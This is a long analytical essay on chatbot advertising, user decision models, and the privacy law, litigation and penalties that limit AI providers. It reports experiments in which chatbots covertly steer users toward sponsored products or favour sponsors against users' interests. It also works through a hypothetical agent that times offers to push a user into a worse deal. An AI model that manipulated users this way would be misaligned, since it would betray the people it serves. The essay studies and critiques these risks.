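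### Who sees ads and what they can switch off

ChatGPT may show ads to adults on the Free and Go plans and to people who are not logged in. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have no ads. OpenAI also keeps ads away from Temporary Chats, accounts that it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18, and conversations about health, mental health and politics.

Free and Go users have several controls, and the differences between them matter:

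- "Personalize ads" decides whether OpenAI may use anything beyond the current conversation and basic context. Turning it off does not remove the ads.
- "Past chats and memory" is a narrower switch. A user can leave personalisation on but exclude these.
- "Delete ads data" clears the history of ads and the topics that OpenAI has associated with the user. The data can stay on its servers for up to 30 days, and the chats themselves remain.
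- "Ads-Free" removes ads from the Free plan in return for fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers cannot choose it.

On individual ads, users can also hide or report them and ask why they appeared.

OpenAI has launched ads both with and without personalisation by default. 444.hu's *Ami elkerülhetetlen volt* (2026), citing an Axios article, reported that personalisation was on by default at launch in the United States. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) reported that OpenAI began in Europe with ads based on the current topic, general location and device type, and promised to ask users before it personalised anything. If users never open the settings, OpenAI therefore uses past chats to choose ads for someone in Ohio but not for someone in Utrecht. AdExchanger writes of users who have "opted into" personalised ads, which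 describes Europe better than the United States.

The system grew quickly. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and from PPC Land's timelines.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Tests begin in the US with logged-in adults on Free and Go. Past chats and ad interactions can already affect selection |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
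| 23 April | People who are not logged in start to see ads |
| 30 April | The US privacy policy discloses purchase data from advertisers |
| 5 May | Advertisers can pay per click and buy ads without going through a sales team |
| 14 May | Custom audiences appear, which let advertisers aim at groups such as their own customers |
| 5 June | Campaigns can aim for purchases and sign-ups instead of clicks |
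| 6 June | Ads reach the UK |
| 15 August | OpenAI tells users in the EEA and Switzerland that unpersonalised ads will start that month |
| 17 August | Scheduled date for advertisers' pixels to match visitors by default, using scrambled details from website forms |
| 16 September | OpenAI tests Sponsored Agents |
| 5 October | OpenAI announces image ads and more tools for measuring sales |
| 21 October | Expansion to 26 more countries brings the total to 89 |

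Sponsored Agents could affect users like Hanneke the most. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent. The business sees what the user writes there. An agency's agent could ask Hanneke directly what she usually charges, and she might answer as openly as she does in the rest of ChatGPT.

*LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) relays a report that LiveRamp, a data broker that matches customer records across businesses, will help advertisers reach their own customers in ChatGPT.

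### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta made a similar change earlier. Since 16 December 2025, it has used conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. In its announcement that October, Meta gave the example of a person who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. It excluded subjects such as religion, health and political views, and left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first. Users could adjust their ad preferences but could not opt out of this use of their chats.

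Meta promises that neither conversations with Muse nor the information the agent keeps will go to its advertising systems. A question about hiking boots can affect a user's ads if she asks Meta AI, but should not if she asks Muse.

The promise does not clearly cover what Muse does elsewhere. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect to the agent automatically if they belong to the same Accounts Centre. If Muse bought boots from a shop that reports its sales to Meta, the shop could pass the sale to Meta's advertising systems, just as it would if the user had bought them herself. This indirect route would be compatible with the wording of Meta's promise. However, this is an inference from how online advertising works, and there is no evidence of how Meta treats such purchases.

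Muse must also ask for approval before every purchase. This protects users from unwanted orders, but each approval or refusal shows what they will accept at a given price, so the log is a good source for a decision model. Meta has no stated plan to sell access to the log. Reports that Meta wants a share of what agents buy are based on fairly general remarks. Alexandr Wang, for example, spoke to Axios about exploring commerce opportunities but did not announce a commission.

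Google sells ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features of its search engine. It has been more cautious with the Gemini app. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads there, which does not rule them out later. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* predicts that Google will eventually use the combined data from its services for more targeted advertising.

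In February 2026, Anthropic pledged in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and answers influenced by advertisers. It said it would explain its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision, so the pledge is a policy that Anthropic can change. Anthropic earns most of its money from subscriptions and businesses, so keeping the pledge costs it less than it would cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users.

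Refusing ads may have attracted customers. Anthropic ran television spots during the Super Bowl that mocked chatbots for inserting ads into personal advice. Claude's downloads peaked at about 225,000 a day in mid-February, compared with about 63,000 the month before, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. A Super Bowl spot brings in customers for almost any product, so the ad-free promise may explain only part of the increase.

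### Why a decision model is worth more than an interest profile

An interest profile lists subjects that someone might spend money on. An advertiser could learn from it that Hanneke works with languages and needs a new chair. A decision model estimates how likely she is to accept a particular offer, and how that changes with the price, the time of day and the alternatives she can see. Both can help a seller find her, but the decision model also helps the seller decide how much to charge.

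OpenAI's sales pitch to advertisers emphasizes users' intent. Samantha Jacobson, who oversees its partnerships for making money from ads, told an industry audience that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less", according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. In her view, what someone is trying to do at that moment matters more than where they live or what car they drive. But intent is only one part of a decision. An advertiser may know that a user wants hiking shoes this week without knowing whether she would pay $120 for them.

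A small example shows what the missing part is worth. Four people want a digital product that costs nothing to copy. They value it at $60, $70, $80 and $120, and each buys if the price is no higher than that. A seller who must charge everyone the same has these options:

- At $60, all four buy and the seller earns $240.
- At $70, three buy and the seller earns $210.
- At $80, two buy and the seller earns $160.
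- At $120, one buys and the seller earns $120.

With four buyers willing to pay at most $60, $70, $80 and $120 for a product, a seller that charges everyone the same price earns the most at $60. It takes in $240, and the buyers together pay $90 less than they would have been willing to. If the seller knew each buyer's limit and could charge it, it would earn $330 and the buyers would lose that $90 benefit.

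| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four values, not who holds them | $60 for everyone | $240 | $90 |
| Who is in the upper half | $60 and $80 | $280 | $50 |
| Everyone's exact limit | $60, $70, $80 and $120 | $330 | $0 |

The total is $330 in every row, so the better information here only moves money from the buyers to the seller. In the second row, the seller captures $40 of the $90 just by knowing which two people are willing to pay more.

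Errors in the seller's estimates would reduce the gain. A seller who asks the last buyer for $125 loses the whole sale, so a careful seller would ask for somewhat less than its estimate. If its estimates were accurate and it took 10% off each, it would earn $297 and leave the buyers $33.

Personal prices can help buyers. Suppose a fifth person, a student, values the product at $40. At a single price, the seller would still charge $60, because selling to all five at $40 would bring in only $200, and the student would not buy. With personal prices, the seller could offer her the product for $35. She would be $5 better off, and the seller would gain a $35 sale.

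Competition is the strongest objection to the example. If another company sold the same product for $60, the person who valued it at $120 would buy it there, however well the first seller knew her. A good personal agent should make this easier by comparing prices that a busy person would not bother to look up. But competition does not protect her if the agent does not show her the other offer. A provider could therefore earn more from a decision model if it also controlled which offers the user saw.

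No large provider is known to sell its users' price limits, and OpenAI's ad rules would forbid giving advertisers this kind of information. The example shows why it would be worth buying.

### How unequal commissions would steer Hanneke

A provider could also profit from the decision model without sharing it, by taking a commission on the deals that its agent arranges. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each sale completed in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

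Suppose two agencies each offer Hanneke a contract for 50,000 words. The first pays 12 cents a word and gives her provider a 2% commission. The second pays 10 cents a word and gives her provider 8%.

| Offer | Hanneke earns | Provider earns |
|---|---|---|
| First agency | €6,000 | €120 |
| Second agency | €5,000 | €400 |

The provider earns €280 more if she takes the contract that pays her €1,000 less. This conflict arises because the agencies pay different commission rates. If both paid 5%, the provider would earn €300 from the first and €250 from the second, so it would also earn more from the contract that pays her more.

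The provider would not need to hide the first offer or lie about it. Suppose that when Hanneke sees both offers at ten in the morning, she picks the better one 90% of the time and the worse one by mistake 10% of the time. On average, the provider earns 0.9 × €120 + 0.1 × €400 = €148, and she earns €5,900.

Now suppose the agent shows her only the second offer at 11.20 in the evening, when she tends to stop comparing. She accepts it 70% of the time. Otherwise she sees both offers the next morning and chooses as before. The provider's average rises to 0.7 × €400 + 0.3 × €148 = €324.40, while hers falls to 0.7 × €5,000 + 0.3 × €5,900 = €5,270. On average, the change earns the provider about €176 more and costs her €630.

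These figures are invented, and a provider might find that users who earn less also cancel sooner. A flat fee per contract would remove the provider's incentive to prefer the second agency, but not its incentive to close deals quickly. A subscription would remove both incentives.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

These examples assume that a chatbot can change what people choose without their noticing. Several experiments have tested this.

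Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot for *GenAI Advertising* (2024) that worked personalised product ads into its answers. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. A company that measured satisfaction only by ratings could therefore conclude that its users were happy with unlabelled ads.

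In a larger study of people's choices, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people select an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which gave those books better positions, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade them to.

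If the participants had ignored the sponsorship, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Search placement therefore hardly changed their choices, while the chatbot changed roughly two in five of them. Most participants did not notice the steering. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce its effect, and when the model was instructed to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% detected the steering. Choosing a book is a small and mostly harmless decision, and people may resist more when a wrong choice costs them €1,000. But even a much weaker effect would make unequal commissions profitable.

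Models also differ in how often they favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. GPT-5.1 disrupted purchases by bringing up sponsored options in 94% of cases. Newer models have replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about current products. But they suggest that training a model to be helpful will not necessarily make it refuse a company's instruction to favour a sponsor.

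Unlike the ads in all three studies, ChatGPT's actual ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI keeps advertisers away from the model that writes it. The studies are evidence of what OpenAI would gain by removing that separation, and of how few users would notice. The ads already look more like a normal answer than they did at first. They began in shaded boxes and later appeared as text without a box, as AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT’s Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress* reports. OpenAI says it still labels them clearly.

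### How much personal data adds to persuasion

The book experiment did not depend on knowing much about the participants. Two large studies from 2025 seem to disagree on whether personal data would have made the chatbot more persuasive.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where they were equally persuasive. Those are odds of about 1.81 to 1, which is the study's widely quoted 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people.

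*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation typically moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added less than one point. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Supplying many factual claims worked best, and the models that persuaded better also made more false claims.

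The studies disagree largely because they make different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 given personal data with a person given none, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised models with unpersonalised ones, which isolates the effect of the data, and their sample was more than 80 times as large. Their estimate is the better guide to the value of a few personal facts in a political argument.

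This evidence may be a poor guide to a decision model. Participants in both studies had a single conversation with a model that had never interacted with them before. Neither model had data on which messages had worked on that person over the past year, or at what hour she stops comparing offers. Changing someone's opinion about immigration also differs from getting her to accept an offer she was already considering. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent with months of someone's real history tries to influence that person's purchases, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

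Together, the results suggest that personal data could be more valuable for choosing an offer than for wording it. The chatbot in the book experiment was already highly persuasive with general techniques, so a few facts about each reader might have added little. But in the pricing example, a seller with no information about individuals could not earn more than $240, however it phrased the offer. If Hanneke's provider wanted to exploit her, the 9 cents would probably be the most useful line in its notes.

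### Hitzig's objection and OpenAI's claim about answers

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the ads began and explained why in The New York Times on 11 February 2026. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried about later versions. She noted that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no other agenda. She argued that OpenAI was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules, and compared this with Facebook, which had weakened its early privacy promises as its advertising business grew.

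The amounts at stake support her argument. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, or less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users. OpenAI's reported internal target for 2030 is $100 billion, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business*, or about $83 for each of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT weekly in October. OpenAI could cover part of the difference by showing more ads to more people. To make each ad more effective, it would need to predict users' choices better or tie ads more closely to ChatGPT's answers.

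OpenAI's conduct since February only partly supports Hitzig's prediction. Within nine months, it began to receive purchase data, allowed advertisers to target their own customers and made the ads look more like answers. But it has kept personalisation out of its European launch and told advertisers not to expect reports on users' prompts. Benji Shomair, its head of monetisation, says the company has refused some of its partners' requests because of its principles. The rules that matter most to Hitzig, on private conversations and independent answers, are still in place. Her prediction was about the long run, so nine months of evidence can't settle it.

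OpenAI's central claim in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company supports this by running ads and answers on separate systems. Answers do influence ads, however, because the orchestrator can read the conversation, including the model's replies.

Keeping the advertising system separate from the model prevents an advertiser's bid from reaching the model during a conversation, but OpenAI could still train the next version on a score that partly reflects advertising revenue. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to the training data and fine-tuning process, users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product.

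Outsiders could still test part of the claim. They could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, show ads to only one account in each pair, and ask both the same questions about products. If the accounts shown ads received more recommendations for advertisers' brands, the claim would be false. Researchers would need roughly 15,000 answers from each group to reliably detect a small effect, such as a rise from 10% to 11% in how often a brand appears.

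This comparison would miss a change that affected every account, for instance if OpenAI trained one model to favour advertisers and gave it to paying subscribers too. Researchers could look for such a change by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts to advertise, and comparing the result with similar brands that don't advertise. Neither test would detect a model that favoured no particular brand but talked about shopping more often, which would create more opportunities for ads. To detect that, researchers would have to count how often answers suggest buying anything.

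An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could provide the most direct evidence by examining which data and scores the company uses to train the answering model, and whether employees responsible for revenue can change them. The auditor would have to repeat this for each new model, because Hitzig's objection is about what the company will do when its rules become expensive to keep.

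## Privacy terms, law and fiduciary duties as limits on the provider

A provider is more likely to keep a rule that costs it money if breaking the rule has legal consequences. Some of these consequences come from the company's own terms, and others from statutes and court decisions that apply regardless of the terms. All of these are policy limits, because the provider can still read the data, but they can leave the provider worse off if it misuses that data.

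### What a privacy policy commits a provider to

A privacy policy describes which personal data a company collects and what it does with them. Many US courts have refused to treat these policies as contracts, though regulators can act against a company for false statements in them. The terms of service are a contract, but the provider drafts them, and they usually restrict what a user can recover. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024, for example, sent most disputes to individual arbitration and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user who had paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much they had lost. European consumer law makes such a cap much harder to enforce.

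A promise not to sell users' data can also leave a provider free to share it. Théodore Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data, which bars them from transferring it to other companies for those companies' own commercial purposes. They still share chats with cloud hosts, review contractors and support firms, mostly under contracts that restrict what the recipients can do.

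Christakis found that at least two of the five let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's training opt-out for the whole conversation, without warning her. He concludes that consumers' protections are overwhelmingly promises, which providers can revise or qualify.

Providers can revise their privacy terms fairly easily. OpenAI's 2024 terms gave users at least 30 days' notice of changes that would materially harm them, and those who disagreed had to stop using the service. Leaving a personal agent can be harder than leaving a chatbot, because the user may lose everything the agent has learned about, for example, four years of negotiations. EU law treats a clause as potentially unfair if it lets a company change a consumer contract without a valid reason stated in that contract. New terms are also legally riskier when a company applies them to data it already holds, which may be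 one reason Anthropic limited its 2025 training terms to new and resumed conversations.

### Why business customers get more

A bank that buys 20,000 accounts at $30 a month pays $7.2 million a year, and its lawyers can refuse to sign until the provider changes a clause. The bank also has legal duties to its customers, so it may be unable to buy the product without promises about storage and staff access. Hanneke has neither the money nor the lawyers, and the provider loses very little if she declines.

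European law widens the difference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. When a bank has an AI model draft letters to its customers, the bank is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. Article 28 then requires a contract under which the provider follows the bank's documented instructions and submits to audits. For most uses of a consumer agent, the provider is the controller, so it decides why and how to use the data, without instructions from a customer.

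Zero data retention, a provider's promise to discard prompts and answers after processing them, is the strongest of the common business terms. It does not suit a personal agent, which needs a memory, but a company that builds its own agent can keep the memory on its own servers and send the provider only what each request needs.

The promise can differ even for the same question on the same device. The National Law Review cites ChatGPT's integration with Apple Intelligence, where OpenAI states that it neither stores nor trains on requests from people who have not connected an account. Once they connect one, their account settings apply. Promises to business customers can also change. In 2026 Anthropic described how it retains conversations of some business customers whose data it had not kept before.

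### When a penalty deters misuse

A simple test of a promise compares what a company gains by breaking it with what it can expect to pay. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, misuse does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a provider could earn $5 from each of 10 million users, or $50 million in total, by using their decision models against them. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million / 0.1 = $500 million to make this unprofitable on average.

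| Gain per user | Users | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10 million | 50% | $100 million |
| $5 | 10 million | 10% | $500 million |
| $5 | 10 million | 1% | $5 billion |
| $200 | 10 million | 10% | $20 billion |

The main weakness of legal penalties is the low chance that misuse will be detected and punished. Somebody has to notice the misuse, prove it and persuade a regulator or court to act. If these steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. The chance of noticing may be well below 50% when a user sees one acceptable offer and never learns of the better ones. Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty, since few legislatures would approve a routine fine of $5 billion.

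The test leaves out several costs. Damage to reputation is probably the largest for a subscription business. If exposure drove away 2 million subscribers who each brought in $100 of profit, the company would lose $200 million, and a fine of just over $300 million would then be enough. A court may also make the company give back what it earned.

Personal liability is missing too. A manager who receives a bonus for higher commissions may have left by the time the company pays a fine, so a penalty that would deter the company may not deter her. The FTC, the US agency that pursued Ring, addressed this problem in its case over a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. Its order bound the chief executive as well as the company, and would still apply to him at future companies.

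The test also depends on someone making the calculation, and no one does when a recommendation system drifts towards late-evening offers on its own. A penalty can still lead a company to check for such drift, but only if managers expect to be blamed for not checking.

### Purpose limitation and design duties under the GDPR

Purpose limitation is the GDPR rule that most directly addresses misuse. A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Regulators judge compatibility by looking at the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect her. If Hanneke connected her email so that her agent could negotiate for her, using the same messages to help an agency pay her less would almost certainly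 fail this test.

Training a new model on those messages is a less clear case, because the provider writes the list of purposes and can include "improving our services" from the start. European regulators advised in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. The provider could meet that objection by writing a longer and more precise list, without reducing what it does.

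Article 25 also requires data protection by design and by default. A company must build safeguards into its systems, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and its default settings must process only the data needed for each purpose. The duty can therefore become stricter as technology improves. In 2018 a regulator could hardly have demanded that a provider lock its own staff out of its AI servers, but the demand becomes more reasonable once competitors do this at an acceptable cost. It is disputed whether a training setting that is on by default complies. In May 2025 a German appeal court refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adults who had not opted out, but private conversations with an agent are much more sensitive than public posts.

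The GDPR also gives Hanneke a right to a copy of her personal data, which can include opinions and conclusions about her, such as the note on her lowest rate. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, though normally not who they were. If somebody at her provider looked up that rate, she could ask for the date and the stated purpose. This would make detection more likely if the log is complete and she has some reason to ask.

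The maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher, as ITPro's *Could years of AI conversations be your biggest security blind spot?* explains. For breaches of Article 25, it is half that. A 4% fine reaches the $500 million of the first example only if the company's revenue is at least $12.5 billion. A smaller provider might profit from the same misuse even if it expected the maximum fine.

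### The Irish action on Grok Bot

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many large technology companies for the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It stopped X from training on third-party data collected by Grok Bot, in an early test of these rules on agents. According to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which relays a Politico report, the collection began in late October 2026 and included personal information the agent found online.

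Dale Sunderland, one of the commissioners, said that agents were not a problem in themselves, but that regulators had to examine whether companies could lawfully train on the data agents collected. This distinction fits the principle of purpose limitation well. A person who sends a friend a holiday photo may accept that the friend's assistant will file it, but is unlikely to expect X to use it to build its next model. The commission was also talking to another company, which it did not name, about similar plans.

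X stopped much sooner than it had in an earlier dispute. Silicon UK's *Ireland Data Regulator Opens X Probe Over Grok AI Training* reports that in that dispute X began giving EU users' posts to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in May 2024 and suspended this only in August, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission had gone to court. The commission opened a formal inquiry into training on those public posts in April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

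When the 2024 court case ended, the Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, how the GDPR applies to training. In December 2024, the board answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could, if necessary, order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully.

The Grok Bot case is encouraging evidence that a regulator can act within weeks when it knows about a practice. It is weaker evidence that regulators can act against hidden misuse, because training on third-party data requires a large pipeline and usually some disclosure, while querying one user's memories may leave no sign outside the company.

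### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's privacy law defines personal information to include inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, predispositions and behaviour, which is very close to a definition of a decision model. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that consumers can generally demand to see such inferences, even if the company generated them internally. But the right to deletion covers information a business has collected "from the consumer", so it may not cover a conclusion the agent drew itself.

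The law also limits a company's handling of data to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection or another compatible purpose. The attorney general relied on this rule in 2025 against Healthline, a health information website that had shared with advertisers article titles suggesting that a reader had a particular illness. Healthline paid $1.55 million, the largest settlement under the law at the time. In the deterrence test, however, a payment of that size would outweigh only a gain of less than $155,000 if the chance of detection was 10%. Consumers cannot sue over most violations, so enforcement depends mainly on the attorney general and the state's privacy agency.

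The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers broken privacy promises. It first used the ban against a retroactive policy change in 2004. Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, had promised not to rent out customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had already collected. The settlement required Gateway to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and to get people's explicit consent before applying such a change to old data. In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit training on user data could be unfair or deceptive.

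Being forced to delete a model can hurt a company more than a fine. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users, the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also used some of the photos to develop its face recognition technology, and a 2021 settlement required it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. An order to delete a large language model could destroy years of work, so a regulator might hesitate to ask for it, and a company would fight it hard.

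The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and violating that order can then bring large penalties. In 2022 Twitter (now X) paid $150 million for breaking a 2011 order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. More than 140 million people had provided these details, so the penalty came to about $1.07 per person. The practice was profitable despite the penalty if it earned Twitter more than that per person.

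Orders like these also last only as long as the FTC supports them. X has asked the agency to end the 2022 order, arguing that it obstructs the company's AI work, and the FTC opened the request to public comment on 3 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

### Chat logs in the New York Times case

A provider may be forced to break a promise it wants to keep. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission, and other newspapers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output to see how often it reproduced their work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting chats, as it had told users it would.

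On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve these chats even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required their deletion, as the law firm Katten notes in *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, but the district judge upheld the order. If a user deleted a chat that summer, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI had to store a copy.

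OpenAI fought the order. Simon Willison, a software developer, saw this as evidence against the common belief that the company trains on everything regardless of its promises. He also expected some paying API customers to look for providers whose retention policies a court had not overridden. The order did not apply to API customers with a zero data retention agreement. A promise never to store data protects users better against such an order than a promise to delete it later, since a company can't preserve records it does not have.

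The order to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the agreement exempted data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so whether a user's deleted chats stayed in the archive depended on where she lived. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the Times was still demanding that the company keep certain data from April to September.

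The next dispute was over what the plaintiffs could read. They had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the proposal, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce all 20 million, as the law firm Jones Walker reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The court considered even chats that didn't involve the works relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers.

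Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but considered them sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could use the material. He also emphasized that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

A small random sample leaves out most chats but can still include at least one from most heavy users. If the logs held 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million would contain one in every thousand. A user with 1,000 chats would then have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample. Even without her name, the details of her work might identify her.

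The plaintiffs later complained that OpenAI had removed too much. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that they counted about 19 billion redactions, which left the chats almost unusable. That would be an average of 950 per chat. In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying millions of chat histories and misrepresenting its ability to search its data, according to *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman) in the New York Daily News, itself one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations blatantly false. In August it denied violating the preservation order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

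Deleting data can protect a provider's users, but an opponent in court may see it as destroying evidence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties to the dispute were still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful. The users whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the case.

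### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned he was under investigation, though his lawyers had not told him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. Heppner argued that legal privilege protected them, but Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in *Memorandum*.

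Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. Rakoff found that Claude was not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. He also found that Heppner had not used Claude to get advice from his lawyers, and added that recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, but Rakoff concluded that it did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

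Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, mainly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. He cited the February 2025 version, when Anthropic still trained on consumers' chats only with their agreement. He did not address whether Anthropic had trained on Heppner's chats. A broad right in a privacy policy can therefore weaken a user's position in court even if the provider never exercises it.

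The ruling is narrower than some warnings suggest. The chats came from a search of Heppner's home, not from Anthropic, so the case did not decide what a provider must disclose. Even a provider unable to read its users' data could not have prevented that search. Rakoff also left open whether privilege might apply if a lawyer had directed the client to use Claude.

Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a self-represented woman kept work product protection despite using ChatGPT, reasoning that AI systems are "tools, not persons", according to The Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026). Courts in Colorado and New York have also declined to find that using a public chatbot automatically ends legal protection. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* attributes the difference partly to the rules, since work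 product protection in federal civil cases extends to material that a party prepares herself, whereas criminal courts have focused on the lawyer's thinking. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's decision flawed and worry that it will deter people from using AI to get legal help.

The law firm Gunderson Dettmer cautions in *Client Insight* (2026) that better contract terms may help with confidentiality but do not create privilege by themselves. Suppose Hanneke sues an American agency over an unpaid invoice and asks her agent what settlement she should accept. Katten points out that US courts generally treat chat logs like other electronic records, and that a user who can export her history probably controls it. So the agency's lawyers could ask her for the log directly, and might find the 9 cents in it.

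### Bankruptcy and new owners

A privacy promise also depends on who owns the company. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held the data of about 15 million customers, and an auction would determine who owned that data next. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies.

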